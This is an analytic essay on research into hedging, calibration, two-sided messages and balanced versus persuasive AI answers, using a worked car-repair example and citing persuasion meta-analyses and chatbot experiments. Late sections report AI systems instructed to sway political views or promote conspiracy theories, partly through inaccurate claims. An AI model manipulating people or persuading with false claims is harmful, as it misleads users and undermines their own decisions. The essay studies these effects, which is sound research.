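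Models also interpret probability phrases such as "unlikely" differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank these phrases in roughly the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. If a model used "unlikely" for a 30% risk and its reader took the word to mean 20%, the reader would worry too little.

People can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy if they get quick feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots, saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence as a percentage, and decided whether the AI was right. They did this 50 times and found out the answer immediately each time. With an overconfident AI, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant that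 the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the people in that version were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

The AI's confidence in this experiment was highly informative: an ideal observer could have used it to judge correctly 97% of the time. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured were far less informative. With enough feedback, a user could learn that an assistant's "very likely" means a 36% chance, but practice with hedges won't help them spot errors that the assistant states without a hedge.

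### Making the wording match the confidence

Developers can train a model to choose better hedges. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this in five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the other nine do not contradict it.
3. Find the phrase that people associate with that share, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
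4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to add a suitable hedge without having to answer ten times.

For example, if six of the other nine answers name the same film director, the share is 67% and the model learns to write that this person "likely" directed the film.

Eikema and colleagues scored how well the wording matched the model's consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. One model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Without the training, asking the model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The training lowered the model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

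This method matches wording to consistency rather than accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it is trained to call that answer "certain". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions with known answers to estimate the gap between the confidence an answer conveys and how often such answers are right. It then corrects the confidence for that gap and rewrites the answer with a hedge that fits.

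That should make the hedges more accurate on average, but it doesn't better distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The correction normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that sounded surer than a right one before the correction will still sound surer, or at best equally sure.

### Whether a hedge makes people check

A hedge on a correct answer does less harm if it leads people to check the answer, because they may find that it was right. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this in a pilot study with six people. Participants saw answers to obscure quiz questions and decided whether to adopt each one. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with "I'm not sure", and some cited a source that had nothing to do with the question. Participants could open the source but couldn't search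 elsewhere.

Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. The hedge lowered adoption from 60% to 50% when the source didn't match the answer, and from 63% to 57% when it did. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge mainly reduced adoption of badly sourced answers. But each adoption rate comes from 60 decisions, so the hedge removed six adoptions when the source didn't match and four when it did. A difference of two decisions is far too small to support their conclusion.

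The effect on checking is much larger, though it also comes from only six people. People who opened a source seem to have used what they found, since they adopted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of answers without a matching source. However, these figures don't fit well with the overall adoption rates. Together they imply that people who never opened the source adopted nearly every answer with a mismatched source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. That could be a reporting error or chance, given the small sample.

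The study also can't show whether checking led to better decisions. It reports adoption by whether the source matched the answer, not by whether the answer was right, and a right answer could have an irrelevant source. In ordinary use, a bad source is probably a better warning sign than in this study, because assistants don't attach irrelevant links on purpose.

### A worked example with 100 answers

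Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its user accepts 90% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged ones, whether they are right or wrong. When the user rejects an answer, they look the question up and find the right answer a fixed share of the time.

If the assistant never hedges, the user accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and rejects the other 6. They also reject 4 of the 40 wrong answers. If their own research is right half the time, they get 5 of those 10 rejected questions right, which makes 59 correct final decisions in total. The table shows how hedging changes the total for users whose own research is less or more accurate.

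| Where the assistant hedges | User right 20% of the time alone | User right 50% of the time alone | User right 80% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 56 | 59 | 62 |
| On 20 wrong answers | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| On 14 wrong and 6 right answers | 55 | 61 | 67 |
| On 8 wrong and 12 right answers, as if at random | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| On all 100 answers | 36 | 54 | 72 |

Hedging only wrong answers helps every user. If some of the hedged answers are right, hedging helps only users who are right more often on their own than the assistant is on those answers. In the third row, the assistant is right on 6 of the 20 answers it hedges (30%), so hedging helps the users who are right 50% or 80% of the time on their own and harms the one who is right 20% of the time.

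The last row shows that even hedging every answer can help someone who would do better without the assistant. This could be why randomly placed hedges raised accuracy in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where people did better without the AI. Such hedges would do harm if the assistant were more accurate than its user, as a capable model often is on technical questions. The table also applies only if users take every hedge as a reason for doubt, but someone who has learned that an assistant hedges everything should ignore its hedges.

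The example also assumes that a hedge deters people equally from right and wrong answers. In the puzzle study, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty lowered acceptance by 38 points for right placements and 16 for wrong ones. At those rates, the 20 hedges in the third row would make the user reject about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. If the user is right half the time alone, the gain of two correct decisions would disappear.

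## Does presenting the other side weaken a conclusion?

An answer can also soften its conclusion by giving reasons against it. Whether this makes the conclusion less persuasive depends partly on whether the answer rebuts those reasons. On average, messages that raise opposing points and rebut them are slightly more persuasive than messages that omit them. Messages that raise opposing points without rebutting them are slightly less persuasive than messages that omit them, at least outside advertising. These findings come from experiments on messages written by people, such as speeches and advertisements, so they may not hold for AI answers.

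### The wartime experiment

During the Second World War, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied whether the US Army's films and broadcasts changed soldiers' opinions. One experiment compared two programmes arguing that the war against Japan would be long. Both pushed opinion in the same direction, and they differed only in that one included arguments on the other side. Their book, *Experiments on Mass Communication*, came out in 1949, and the Social Science Research Council published a summary that June.

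The two-sided programme worked better on soldiers of greater intellectual ability, whatever their initial view, and on soldiers who initially disagreed with its conclusion. It was least effective with less able soldiers who already agreed, and may have moved some of them slightly towards the opposite view.

Able or sceptical soldiers had probably already thought of some opposing arguments and would have noticed if a programme ignored them, so hearing those arguments may have reassured them. Soldiers who already agreed and had never heard the opposing arguments may instead have learned from the programme that there were reasons to doubt.

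The experiment is a weak basis for a general rule because it covered only one topic. When Army officials kept asking Hovland's team whether one medium worked better than another, the team replied that answering would require a sizable sample of products from each medium, just as a study needs a sample of people. Comparing one-sided and two-sided messages likewise requires a sizable sample of each.

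### Rebutting an objection and only mentioning it

Some later experiments used refutational messages, which answer the opposing points, and others used non-refutational ones, which leave them unanswered. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) pooled the results for each kind separately. Refutational messages persuaded more than one-sided messages, which persuaded more than non-refutational ones. A 1987 meta-analysis had found the same order, and *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) confirmed it in a new experiment with 17 messages.

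The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999, covering 107 studies and 20,111 people. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises its results as correlations (r) between the version people read and how far it persuaded them. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones (average r = 0.08 across 42 studies), while non-refutational messages were less persuasive (average r = −0.05 across the other 65).

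For effects this small, d is about twice r. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier, rebutting the other side adds about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and mentioning it without rebutting it subtracts about 2.5.

In O'Keefe's 1999 analysis, messages outside advertising were less persuasive when they mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them. The average effect of −0.05 includes advertisements, so the loss for other messages was probably somewhat larger.

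Few of the experiments were large enough to detect either effect reliably. The 107 studies averaged 188 people each. By the usual formula, a two-group experiment needs about 1,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting r = 0.08, and about 3,100 for r = −0.05. The result of any one small study, for or against two-sided messages, therefore mostly reflects chance.

Allen's meta-analysis also casts doubt on part of the wartime result. Allen expected that which kind of message worked better would depend on whether the audience already agreed. This prediction came from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory about how closely people think about a message's arguments. The pooled results instead fit a rival idea, the discounting hypothesis, which holds that people give less weight to a speaker who seems to be leaving something out.

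### Three explanations

Discounting can't be the whole explanation. A message that admits an objection without rebutting it is as candid as one that rebuts it, so if only candour mattered, both should be more persuasive than a one-sided message. Researchers have proposed two further effects. A rebuttal can answer an objection the reader already had, and any mention of an objection can introduce it to a reader who hadn't thought of it.

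The example of the eight-year-old car shows how these two effects combine. As before, the owner starts 40% sure that repair is worthwhile, the case for repair has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the point that a newer car uses less fuel has a ratio of 1/2. Suppose a good rebuttal shows how small the fuel saving is and so weakens that point to a ratio of 0.9.

| What the answer includes | Belief of an owner new to the fuel point | Belief of an owner who already knew it |
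|---|---|---|
| Case for repair only | 73% | 73% |
| Case for repair and the fuel point, not rebutted | 57% | 73% |
| Case for repair and the fuel point, rebutted | 71% | 83% |

As in the earlier example, mentioning the objection without rebutting it lowers belief only for an owner who had never thought about fuel. With a rebuttal, that owner's belief falls by just 2 points, because what remains of the objection is weak. The belief of the owner who already knew about fuel rises by 10 points, because they had given the objection too much weight in their starting figure of 40%.

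With these numbers, mentioning the objection without rebutting it lowers average belief unless every reader already knows it. Rebutting it raises average belief if more than about 18% of readers already know it. These results match the direction of O'Keefe's two averages, even if nobody trusts the speaker more. They also fit the wartime experiment if the able and sceptical soldiers were the ones who already knew the opposing arguments.

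Credibility helps to explain why advertising is different. People expect an advertisement to hide the product's faults, so one that admits a fault surprises them. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), which tested two-sided messages about homeopathy, reviews earlier advertising research in which two-sided advertisements seemed more credible than one-sided ones and produced better attitudes to the brand and stronger intentions to buy. It also cites a 1953 suggestion by Hovland and colleagues that two-sided messages help most when the audience has reason to distrust the speaker. In an advertisement, the gain in trust may outweigh the effect of the objection. A public health leaflet has less distrust to overcome, so including an objection may only make it less persuasive.

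By this logic, the effect of candour in an AI answer should depend on whether the reader suspects bias. Someone who thinks an assistant is steering them towards a sponsor's product may think better of it when it mentions a drawback. Someone who already considers it neutral has less reason to change their opinion of it, and will mostly notice the drawback.

The same review also cites Crowley and Hoyer (1994), who argued that rebuttal is especially important when the opposing point concerns something the audience cares about. For example, an advertisement can admit without explanation that a laptop comes in only two colours, but it needs to explain why the battery lasts only two hours.

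O'Keefe concludes from the averages that an honest speaker need not choose between arguing well and persuading people. Theories of good argument require people to defend their views against objections, and doing so seems to make them more persuasive. But a fluent rebuttal of a sound objection would also raise belief, leaving the user more confident in bad advice. An AI that can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection could easily have this effect.

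### Why one answer is hard to predict

An average effect may be a poor guide to the effect of a particular message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 writing choices, such as whether to use humour, tell a story or present both sides. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. The median of the 30 average effects was r = 0.10, or about 5 points on the scale used above.

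Presenting both sides had the smallest average effect of all 30, at r = −0.002. This average is close to zero because it combines two effects that nearly cancel out. Refutational messages averaged 0.08 across 42 studies, and non-refutational messages averaged −0.05 across 65.

O'Keefe and Hoeken give two ranges around that average. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.035 to 0.030, shows how precisely the studies estimate the average. The 95% prediction interval, from −0.277 to 0.273, shows where the effect in the next similar study is likely to fall. The prediction interval can be much wider. A researcher who has measured 10,000 men knows their average height to within a few millimetres, but the next man measured could still be 20 centimetres taller than average.

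The average effect of presenting both sides is within about 2 points of zero, but the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 14. Ranges this wide are normal in this field. For 28 of the 30 choices (93%), the plausible range for a new study (the prediction interval) included both gains and losses.

Whether a two-sided message rebuts the opposing points explains only about a fifth of the variance between studies, based on a rough calculation from the average effects of 0.08 for messages that rebut them and −0.05 for messages that don't. If the remaining variation is similar for both kinds of message and roughly follows a bell curve, a message that rebuts the opposing points has about a 74% chance of being more persuasive than its one-sided counterpart, and one that doesn't has about a 34% chance.

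O'Keefe and Hoeken found much the same when they split the studies by features of the message or the audience. Of 93 average effects, each calculated from studies that shared one such feature, 97% still had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions. They acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right features yet. Those in the meta-analyses were mostly easy to code from a published report, such as the audience's sex, and subtler ones might predict the effect better. Given the car example, one good candidate is whether readers already know the objection, but that takes extra work to measure.

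The averages therefore don't help a developer much in predicting whether a single answer about a car will persuade its owner. They are more useful for setting a policy, because an average effect of 3 or 4 points can add up to a substantial gain or loss across millions of answers, even if the effect is reversed in a quarter or a third of cases.

The range for an assistant's own answers may also be narrower. The 107 studies differed in topic, audience, decade, method and wording, and all these differences widen the interval. Allen and colleagues found consistent effects across their 17 messages, perhaps because they tested them all in one experiment. But O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that most persuasion experiments use a single pair of messages, a practice Hovland's team had warned about when comparing media.

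Only two of the 30 choices had prediction intervals entirely on one side of zero. One was a sales technique in which the seller confuses people with an odd phrase before making the pitch. The other was giving more evidence, which averaged r = 0.225 across 31 studies, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.395. When an opposing point might weaken a sound conclusion, adding another good reason for the conclusion is safer than deleting the opposing point. That fits the finding by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues that extra facts and sources restored much of the influence that AI answers lost by hedging.

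### Leaving out the verdict

Some answers set out considerations and let the reader draw the conclusion. Across 17 studies with 3,110 people, messages that stated their conclusion persuaded more than otherwise identical messages that didn't, by an average of r = 0.10, or about 5 points. One of those studies, from 1996, compared AIDS announcements with and without an explicit recommendation to use condoms. People may resent being told what to think, or may hold more firmly to a conclusion they reached themselves, but any such effects were too small to make leaving out the conclusion more persuasive on average.

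O'Keefe looked for audiences who might be more persuaded when the conclusion was left unstated and found none. Stating the conclusion appeared to have the same advantage for more and less educated people, and for people who initially agreed and disagreed with the message. This counts against the idea that an assistant should give experts only the considerations because they can work out the conclusion themselves.

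*Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) reports that a second meta-analysis, by Cruz in 1998, reached the same conclusion using a different set of studies. But in a 1991 advertising study by Sawyer and Howard, the version that left its conclusion unstated was more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for the effect of stating the conclusion runs from −0.185 to 0.373, so most new studies should favour a stated conclusion, but some could favour an unstated one.

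More detailed conclusions were also more persuasive than general ones, again by about r = 0.10, across 18 studies with 11,105 people. A 1970 experiment, for example, compared general advice on dental care with specific instructions. "Book the repair this week and ask for a written quote" may therefore be more persuasive than "repair it". A caveat such as "unless the frame has rusted through" also makes advice more specific, but these studies varied the detail about what to do, not about when the advice would fail.

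In nearly all of this research, the version without a conclusion still argued for one side. A viewer who hears several reasons to use condoms can guess that the announcement is meant to encourage it. A reader who gets one reason to repair a car and one to replace it can't infer a verdict this way, so the loss from omitting the verdict could be larger in a balanced answer than in these studies. The comparison also means something different when an answer really takes no side, because a reader who ends up undecided has understood it correctly.

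Writers sometimes omit a conclusion because they think the evidence doesn't support one. In that case, "the evidence doesn't settle this" is itself a conclusion. If an answer gives only the arguments for each side without saying this, readers can't tell whether the question is close or the assistant declined to answer it.

### When equal space misleads

Giving both sides the same amount of space can change what people think experts believe. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested this with the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They assigned 327 people to read a news article with claims for and against a link, an article with only one of the two sides, or an unrelated article. People who read the article with both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts disagreed.

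The researchers' statistical analysis suggested that people became less certain because they thought experts were divided. If an article quotes one expert on each side, a reader who knows nothing else about the subject may reasonably assume that the quotes reflect the state of the field. The article is at fault for presenting a misleading sample.

In experiments reported in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed everyone a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. On the high-consensus issues, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed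 enough to guide government policy.

A careful reader should not have reacted this way. If 38 of 40 experts agree, reading one comment from each side doesn't change that count, and the reader can see that someone chose the comments to show both views. A good point from the dissenter could legitimately change the reader's mind about which side is right, but it gives no reason to revise how many experts are on each side. Readers apparently give vivid disagreement between two people too much weight, even when they also see the correct numbers.

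Stating plainly where the evidence lies seems to help. In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that presenting the two sides on climate change as equals lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, and that adding a statement about the weight of the evidence reduced this effect. Such statements may not remove the effect completely, since Koehler's readers also had accurate information about the experts and still misjudged them. The two results might differ because the information took different forms. Readers have to work out what a count of experts implies, whereas a statement such as "nearly all climate scientists reject this argument" makes the implication explicit.

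The experiments in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* show how hard it can be to fully restore a conclusion's effect when people want to believe the weaker side. In the third and largest, 516 people who believed in homeopathy all read that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. One group read only this. The other four also read about individual studies that had found homeopathy to work, either before or after reading about the overall evidence. Two of those four stopped after each text to rate how trustworthy research on homeopathy was.

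People who read only about the consensus gave up their belief most often. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The exception was the version in which people first read about the favourable studies, then rated the research, and then learned what the research as a whole showed. They may have found the research awkward to dismiss because they had just called it trustworthy.

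Among people who gave those ratings, those who read the favourable studies first were 18 percentage points more likely to end up disbelieving in homeopathy than those who read the consensus first. Without the ratings, the order made no significant difference. AI assistants rarely ask readers partway through an answer what they think of the evidence, so moving the opposing point from the end to the beginning may achieve little.

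These results also count against the wartime finding that opponents respond better to both sides. All the participants started out opposed to the message, and acknowledging their side mostly made the message less effective. The studies favourable to their side may have been new to many of them, in which case the message gave them fresh evidence for what they already believed. In other recent experiments by Xu and Petty, which the same work reviews, acknowledging people's position made those with strong attitudes say they were more open to opposing views, perhaps because they felt respected, but it did not change their attitudes.

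Readers may still need to hear about the contrary studies. Someone who finds them later on a homeopath's website could conclude that they were deliberately left out of the earlier message. The experiments measured belief within one session, so they could not detect any later benefit from mentioning these studies.

### Applying the findings to the car answers

The table below applies the average effects from these studies to the plain answer, "Repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car." None of the studies tested an AI, so the figures are inferences from messages that people wrote. The point values assume a standard deviation of 25, and the chances are rough estimates from the prediction intervals.

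| Change to the plain answer | Average in human studies | Expected change in belief | Chance of the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention fuel and rebut it | r = 0.08 | Gain of 4 points | About 1 in 4 |
| Mention fuel without a rebuttal | r = −0.05 | Loss of 2.5 points | About 1 in 3 |
| Remove the verdict | r = −0.10 | Loss of 5 points | About 1 in 5 |

The answer with both sides and no verdict makes the last two changes at once. If their effects add up, it loses about 7.5 points, but O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that nobody knows whether they do. A loss of that size would be about half of the 15.6 points by which neutral AI answers moved people in Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues' experiment, although the two figures come from very different studies. The loss could well be larger, because a reader can't work out the missing verdict from one sentence on each side.

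Objections may also have a larger effect in short AI answers because they make up more of the argument. A speech can mention two objections among a dozen supporting points, while in the car answer, the sentence about fuel is one of only two reasons. But many owners would already guess that a newer car uses less fuel, so reading that sentence should reduce their confidence only a little.

Unlike soldiers listening to a broadcast, an owner can ask a follow-up question. Asking "Does the fuel saving change your answer?" would get an unrebutted point rebutted in a few seconds. Mentioning an opposing point without rebutting it might therefore weaken a conclusion less in conversation than in print, but only for people who ask.

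An answer can create false balance even when it includes a verdict. From "Repair it" alone, the owner learns which option is better but not by how much. In the earlier example, the repair cost £300 and a comparable car cost £9,000. Suppose the newer car would save £200 a year in fuel. The assistant could write: "Repair it. A newer car would save you about £200 a year in fuel, but recovering the extra £8,700 would take more than 40 years." This answer includes the opposing point and shows that the fuel saving is far too small to justify the price.

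The assistant shouldn't dismiss the objection if it could be right for the owner. On the same figures, an owner who drives five times as far might save £1,000 a year and recover the difference in under nine years. If the old car also needs frequent repairs, replacing it could be the better choice. An assistant that doesn't know the owner's mileage could give the calculation and the mileage at which the answer would change. Owners who drive a lot would then rightly be less convinced by "repair it".

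## Does a balanced AI change minds less than one that argues a case?

A chatbot that argues for one side of a political question changes more minds than one that presents both sides. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, telling chatbots to argue a case raised the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side by about 10 percentage points. A balanced chatbot had no measurable effect on which side people took. But the balanced chatbot reached no conclusion, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an AI reaches one and then adds "on the other hand".

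### What developers ask of their models

Users see balanced answers to political questions partly because AI companies ask for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells the model to lean towards balanced information on these questions and avoid volunteering political opinions. It also tells Claude to present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morals, stay accurate, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked.

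If someone asks whether the government should pay people to scrap old cars, Claude should give more than one view, because people disagree about how much cleaner air is worth to taxpayers. If they ask whether new cars generally emit less nitrogen oxide than 20-year-old ones, Claude can simply say yes, because the evidence is settled. Askell and Carlsmith also object to help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", so they aren't asking for balance everywhere.

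Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models on descriptions of the character it wants them to have. One of these descriptions commits Claude not to produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. However, the constitution lets businesses that build products on Claude change its political defaults within limits.

OpenAI has a similar aim. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it promised to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. It published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the rules are now organised around five values, including honesty and support for people's ability to make their own choices. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company added principles on helping users understand and decide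 for themselves, and removed most of its detailed style rules.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar overall. Under one passage he quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. That gives a model a reason to mention an opposing point the user has missed.

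These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit that their models fall short of it. To see what models actually write, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took users' questions from 1,019 political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other AI models then judged the old and new replies. In the 883 conversations with usable verdicts from every judge, 81% of the original ChatGPT replies were rated neutral by at least two judges. For the newer models, that share ranged from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model gave more replies that were judged liberal than conservative.

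The judges agreed only modestly, so these percentages are rough. A neutral reply may also not be balanced, since a plain summary of a law takes no side but doesn't present opposing views either. Still, a typical political answer probably doesn't argue a case.

### Telling a chatbot to take a side

The same team ran the experiment on persuasion. Each participant considered four topics (gun control, immigration, police and taxes), with one policy proposal on each. For most proposals, they first chatted with an AI for three minutes. They then chose to support or oppose the proposal. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned them to one of six conditions:

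| Condition | What the chatbot was told | Odds of choosing the conservative side (1 = no difference) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | Comparison group | – |
| Neutral | Present both sides | 1.03 | 0.84 to 1.27 |
| Base, conservative-leaning model | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Base, liberal-leaning model | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
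| Explicit, conservative | Argue the conservative side | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Explicit, liberal | Argue the liberal side | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

The neutral row compares the neutral group with people who had no conversation, using a 90% interval. Each of the last four rows compares its group with those two groups combined, using a 95% interval.

The "base" and "explicit" conditions differ only in the hidden instructions. Both used the models that the researchers had already found to lean furthest each way on each topic. In the base condition, a model that leaned conservative on taxes discussed taxes as it normally would. In the explicit condition, the researchers instructed it to argue the conservative side. Participants didn't know which model they had or whether it had a side.

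Explicitly instructing the chatbot to argue raised the share of people who took its side by an estimated 10.6 percentage points compared with base conversations, which lacked those instructions. Base conversations had an effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average effect across both kinds was 3.5 points, all of it from the chatbots instructed to argue. That average is larger than the effects of campaign advertisements that the team cites for comparison.

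The main analysis kept 391 cases in which participants sat through the three minutes without typing anything. Dropping them made little difference.

### Why ordinary answers had no effect

The base chatbots may not have argued for any position. The researchers had chosen the models based on their political lean in tests where they played a voter, a legislator or a judge and had to give a short answer, such as "Support" or "Oppose". A model could lean left on such a test and still discuss gun control even-handedly for three minutes. The team also found that judges rated most ordinary political replies as neutral, which fits this explanation.

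The labels do not seem to have hidden an effect. Most models in the study lean liberal, so the most conservative one available on a topic might still argue a mildly liberal case. If both base chatbots had pushed people to the left, they would not have differed from each other, but both would have differed from the comparison group, and neither did.

As evidence that their instructions had worked, Aldahoul and colleagues reported that 60% of explicit conversations "ended on" the chatbot's side, compared with 50% of base conversations. This 10-point gap matches the main result, which suggests that "ended on" refers to the side the participant chose. If so, the figures repeat that result and don't show what the chatbots argued. Having people rate how one-sided the transcripts were would show whether the instructions worked.

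Arguing a case doesn't guarantee persuasion either. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or read a fixed statement on it. The topics included whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. A chatbot that starts as an advocate can therefore end up conceding much of the other side's case, which is another reason to check transcripts. With about 90 people in each of three groups, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

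### What stopping for futility means

Aldahoul and colleagues planned to recruit up to 2,000 people in waves of 500. After about 1,500, they calculated the chance that the full study would find a significant effect of the base chatbots, given the results so far. They had decided in advance to stop for futility if that chance fell below 20%. It was close to zero, so they stopped.

Such a rule can't create a false positive, because it only allows researchers to give up early, so the team could test its results at the usual 5% threshold. But the rule can cause researchers to miss a real effect, because an unlucky run of early data looks the same as no effect.

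The margin of error is therefore better evidence than the decision to stop, which only weakly suggests that ordinary answers have no influence. The odds ratio between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning base chatbots was 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.17. If people would otherwise split evenly, a ratio of 1.17 means roughly 52% choose the conservative side after one chatbot and 48% after the other. The team had decided beforehand that the smallest difference worth caring about was 1.56, or roughly 56% against 44%. Recruiting the last 500 people would have narrowed the margin by only about an eighth.

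An effect of 2 points in each direction could still matter in a close election, or if it added up over repeated conversations. The experiment measured opinions immediately after one short chat, so it can't show what happens to someone who asks the same assistant about politics every week.

### Whether balance leaves minds unchanged

The neutral chatbot didn't change the overall split between the two sides, but it may have changed individual minds. If it persuaded ten supporters of a proposal to oppose it and ten opponents to support it, the totals would stay the same. The researchers couldn't count such switches because participants gave no opinion before the chat. The chatbot could also have left people less certain of their views, which wouldn't show up in a choice between "support" and "oppose".

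The estimate is also less precise than "no effect" suggests. The upper end of its margin of error, 1.27, is slightly above 1.25, the smallest effect for a single condition that the team considered meaningful. Only the neutral condition used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it differs from the explicit chatbots in both model and instructions. The base and explicit chatbots differ only in their instructions.

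Even with a perfect measurement, we should expect this kind of balance to have a small net effect, because a chatbot that gives both sides and no verdict doesn't favor a side for people to move towards. In terms of the car example, the experiment compares a chatbot that argues for repair with one that gives a reason for each option but no recommendation. It doesn't test the equivalent of a chatbot that says "repair it" and then mentions the fuel a newer car would save.

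### More facts, split between two sides

Balanced and one-sided answers can also differ in how many facts they contain, and facts seem to account for much of AI's persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from people who discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers had the AI try to persuade people of an assigned position, and varied the model, its training and its instructions.

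The number of checkable claims the AI made (its information density) was one of the best predictors of how much people changed their minds. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it about 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. This agrees with the earlier findings on supporting detail in hedged AI answers and in human messages.

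A balanced answer may include more facts than a one-sided one, but some of them pull the other way. As an invented example, suppose each fact about the scrappage scheme moves a reader one point towards the side it supports:

| Answer about the scheme | Facts in favour | Facts against | Movement in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short case for it | 4 | 0 | 4 points |
| Long case for it | 8 | 0 | 8 points |
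| Long answer, evenly split | 4 | 4 | 0 points |
| Long case for it, plus objections | 8 | 4 | 4 points |

The last answer moves the reader as far as the short one-sided case, although a third of its facts count against the scheme. It moves the reader half as far as the long one-sided case. Whether a researcher finds that the opposing facts weakened the conclusion therefore depends on which one-sided answer they compare it with.

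There are two fair ways to compare a balanced answer with a one-sided one. Adding four objections to the long case measures the effect of the objections, which suits a developer who will let answers grow longer to include the other side. Replacing four of the long case's supporting facts with objections keeps the length the same, but also removes half the case for the scheme. This comparison suits a developer who wants short answers and has to cut something to make room.

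The effects of real facts won't add up this neatly. The eighth supporting point probably adds less than the first, and a reader who already knew an objection may have a higher opinion of an answer that acknowledges it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues couldn't measure how much each opposing fact weakens the effect, because their AI used its facts to support one side. Their evidence on fact density is also partly correlational, so conversations with more facts may have been better argued in other ways.

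They also found that the training and instructions that made the AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. Some of the information that persuaded people was therefore wrong, and an answer with more claims isn't necessarily better informed.

### Accuracy and balance are different

An accurate answer contains only true statements, but it can still be unbalanced if it leaves out important considerations on one side. For example, an AI could tell a user that scrapping old cars takes some of the dirtiest vehicles off the road without mentioning the pollution from building their replacements.

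In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI instructed to argue either for it or against it. The AI could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, but its ability to promote them fell sharply when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

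The AI still had instructions to argue for the conspiracy theory, so asking it for both sides did not cause the fall. The most likely explanation is that few true facts support a false theory, and the AI had been relying on false or misleading ones. An AI arguing against the theory has plenty of true facts, so the same rule should reduce its persuasiveness much less.

However, the accuracy rule may have changed more than accuracy. An AI that can't invent evidence for a theory may admit that the evidence is weak, make fewer claims or sound less certain. Each of those alone could reduce belief. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare conversations that were equally accurate but differed in how many objections the AI conceded.

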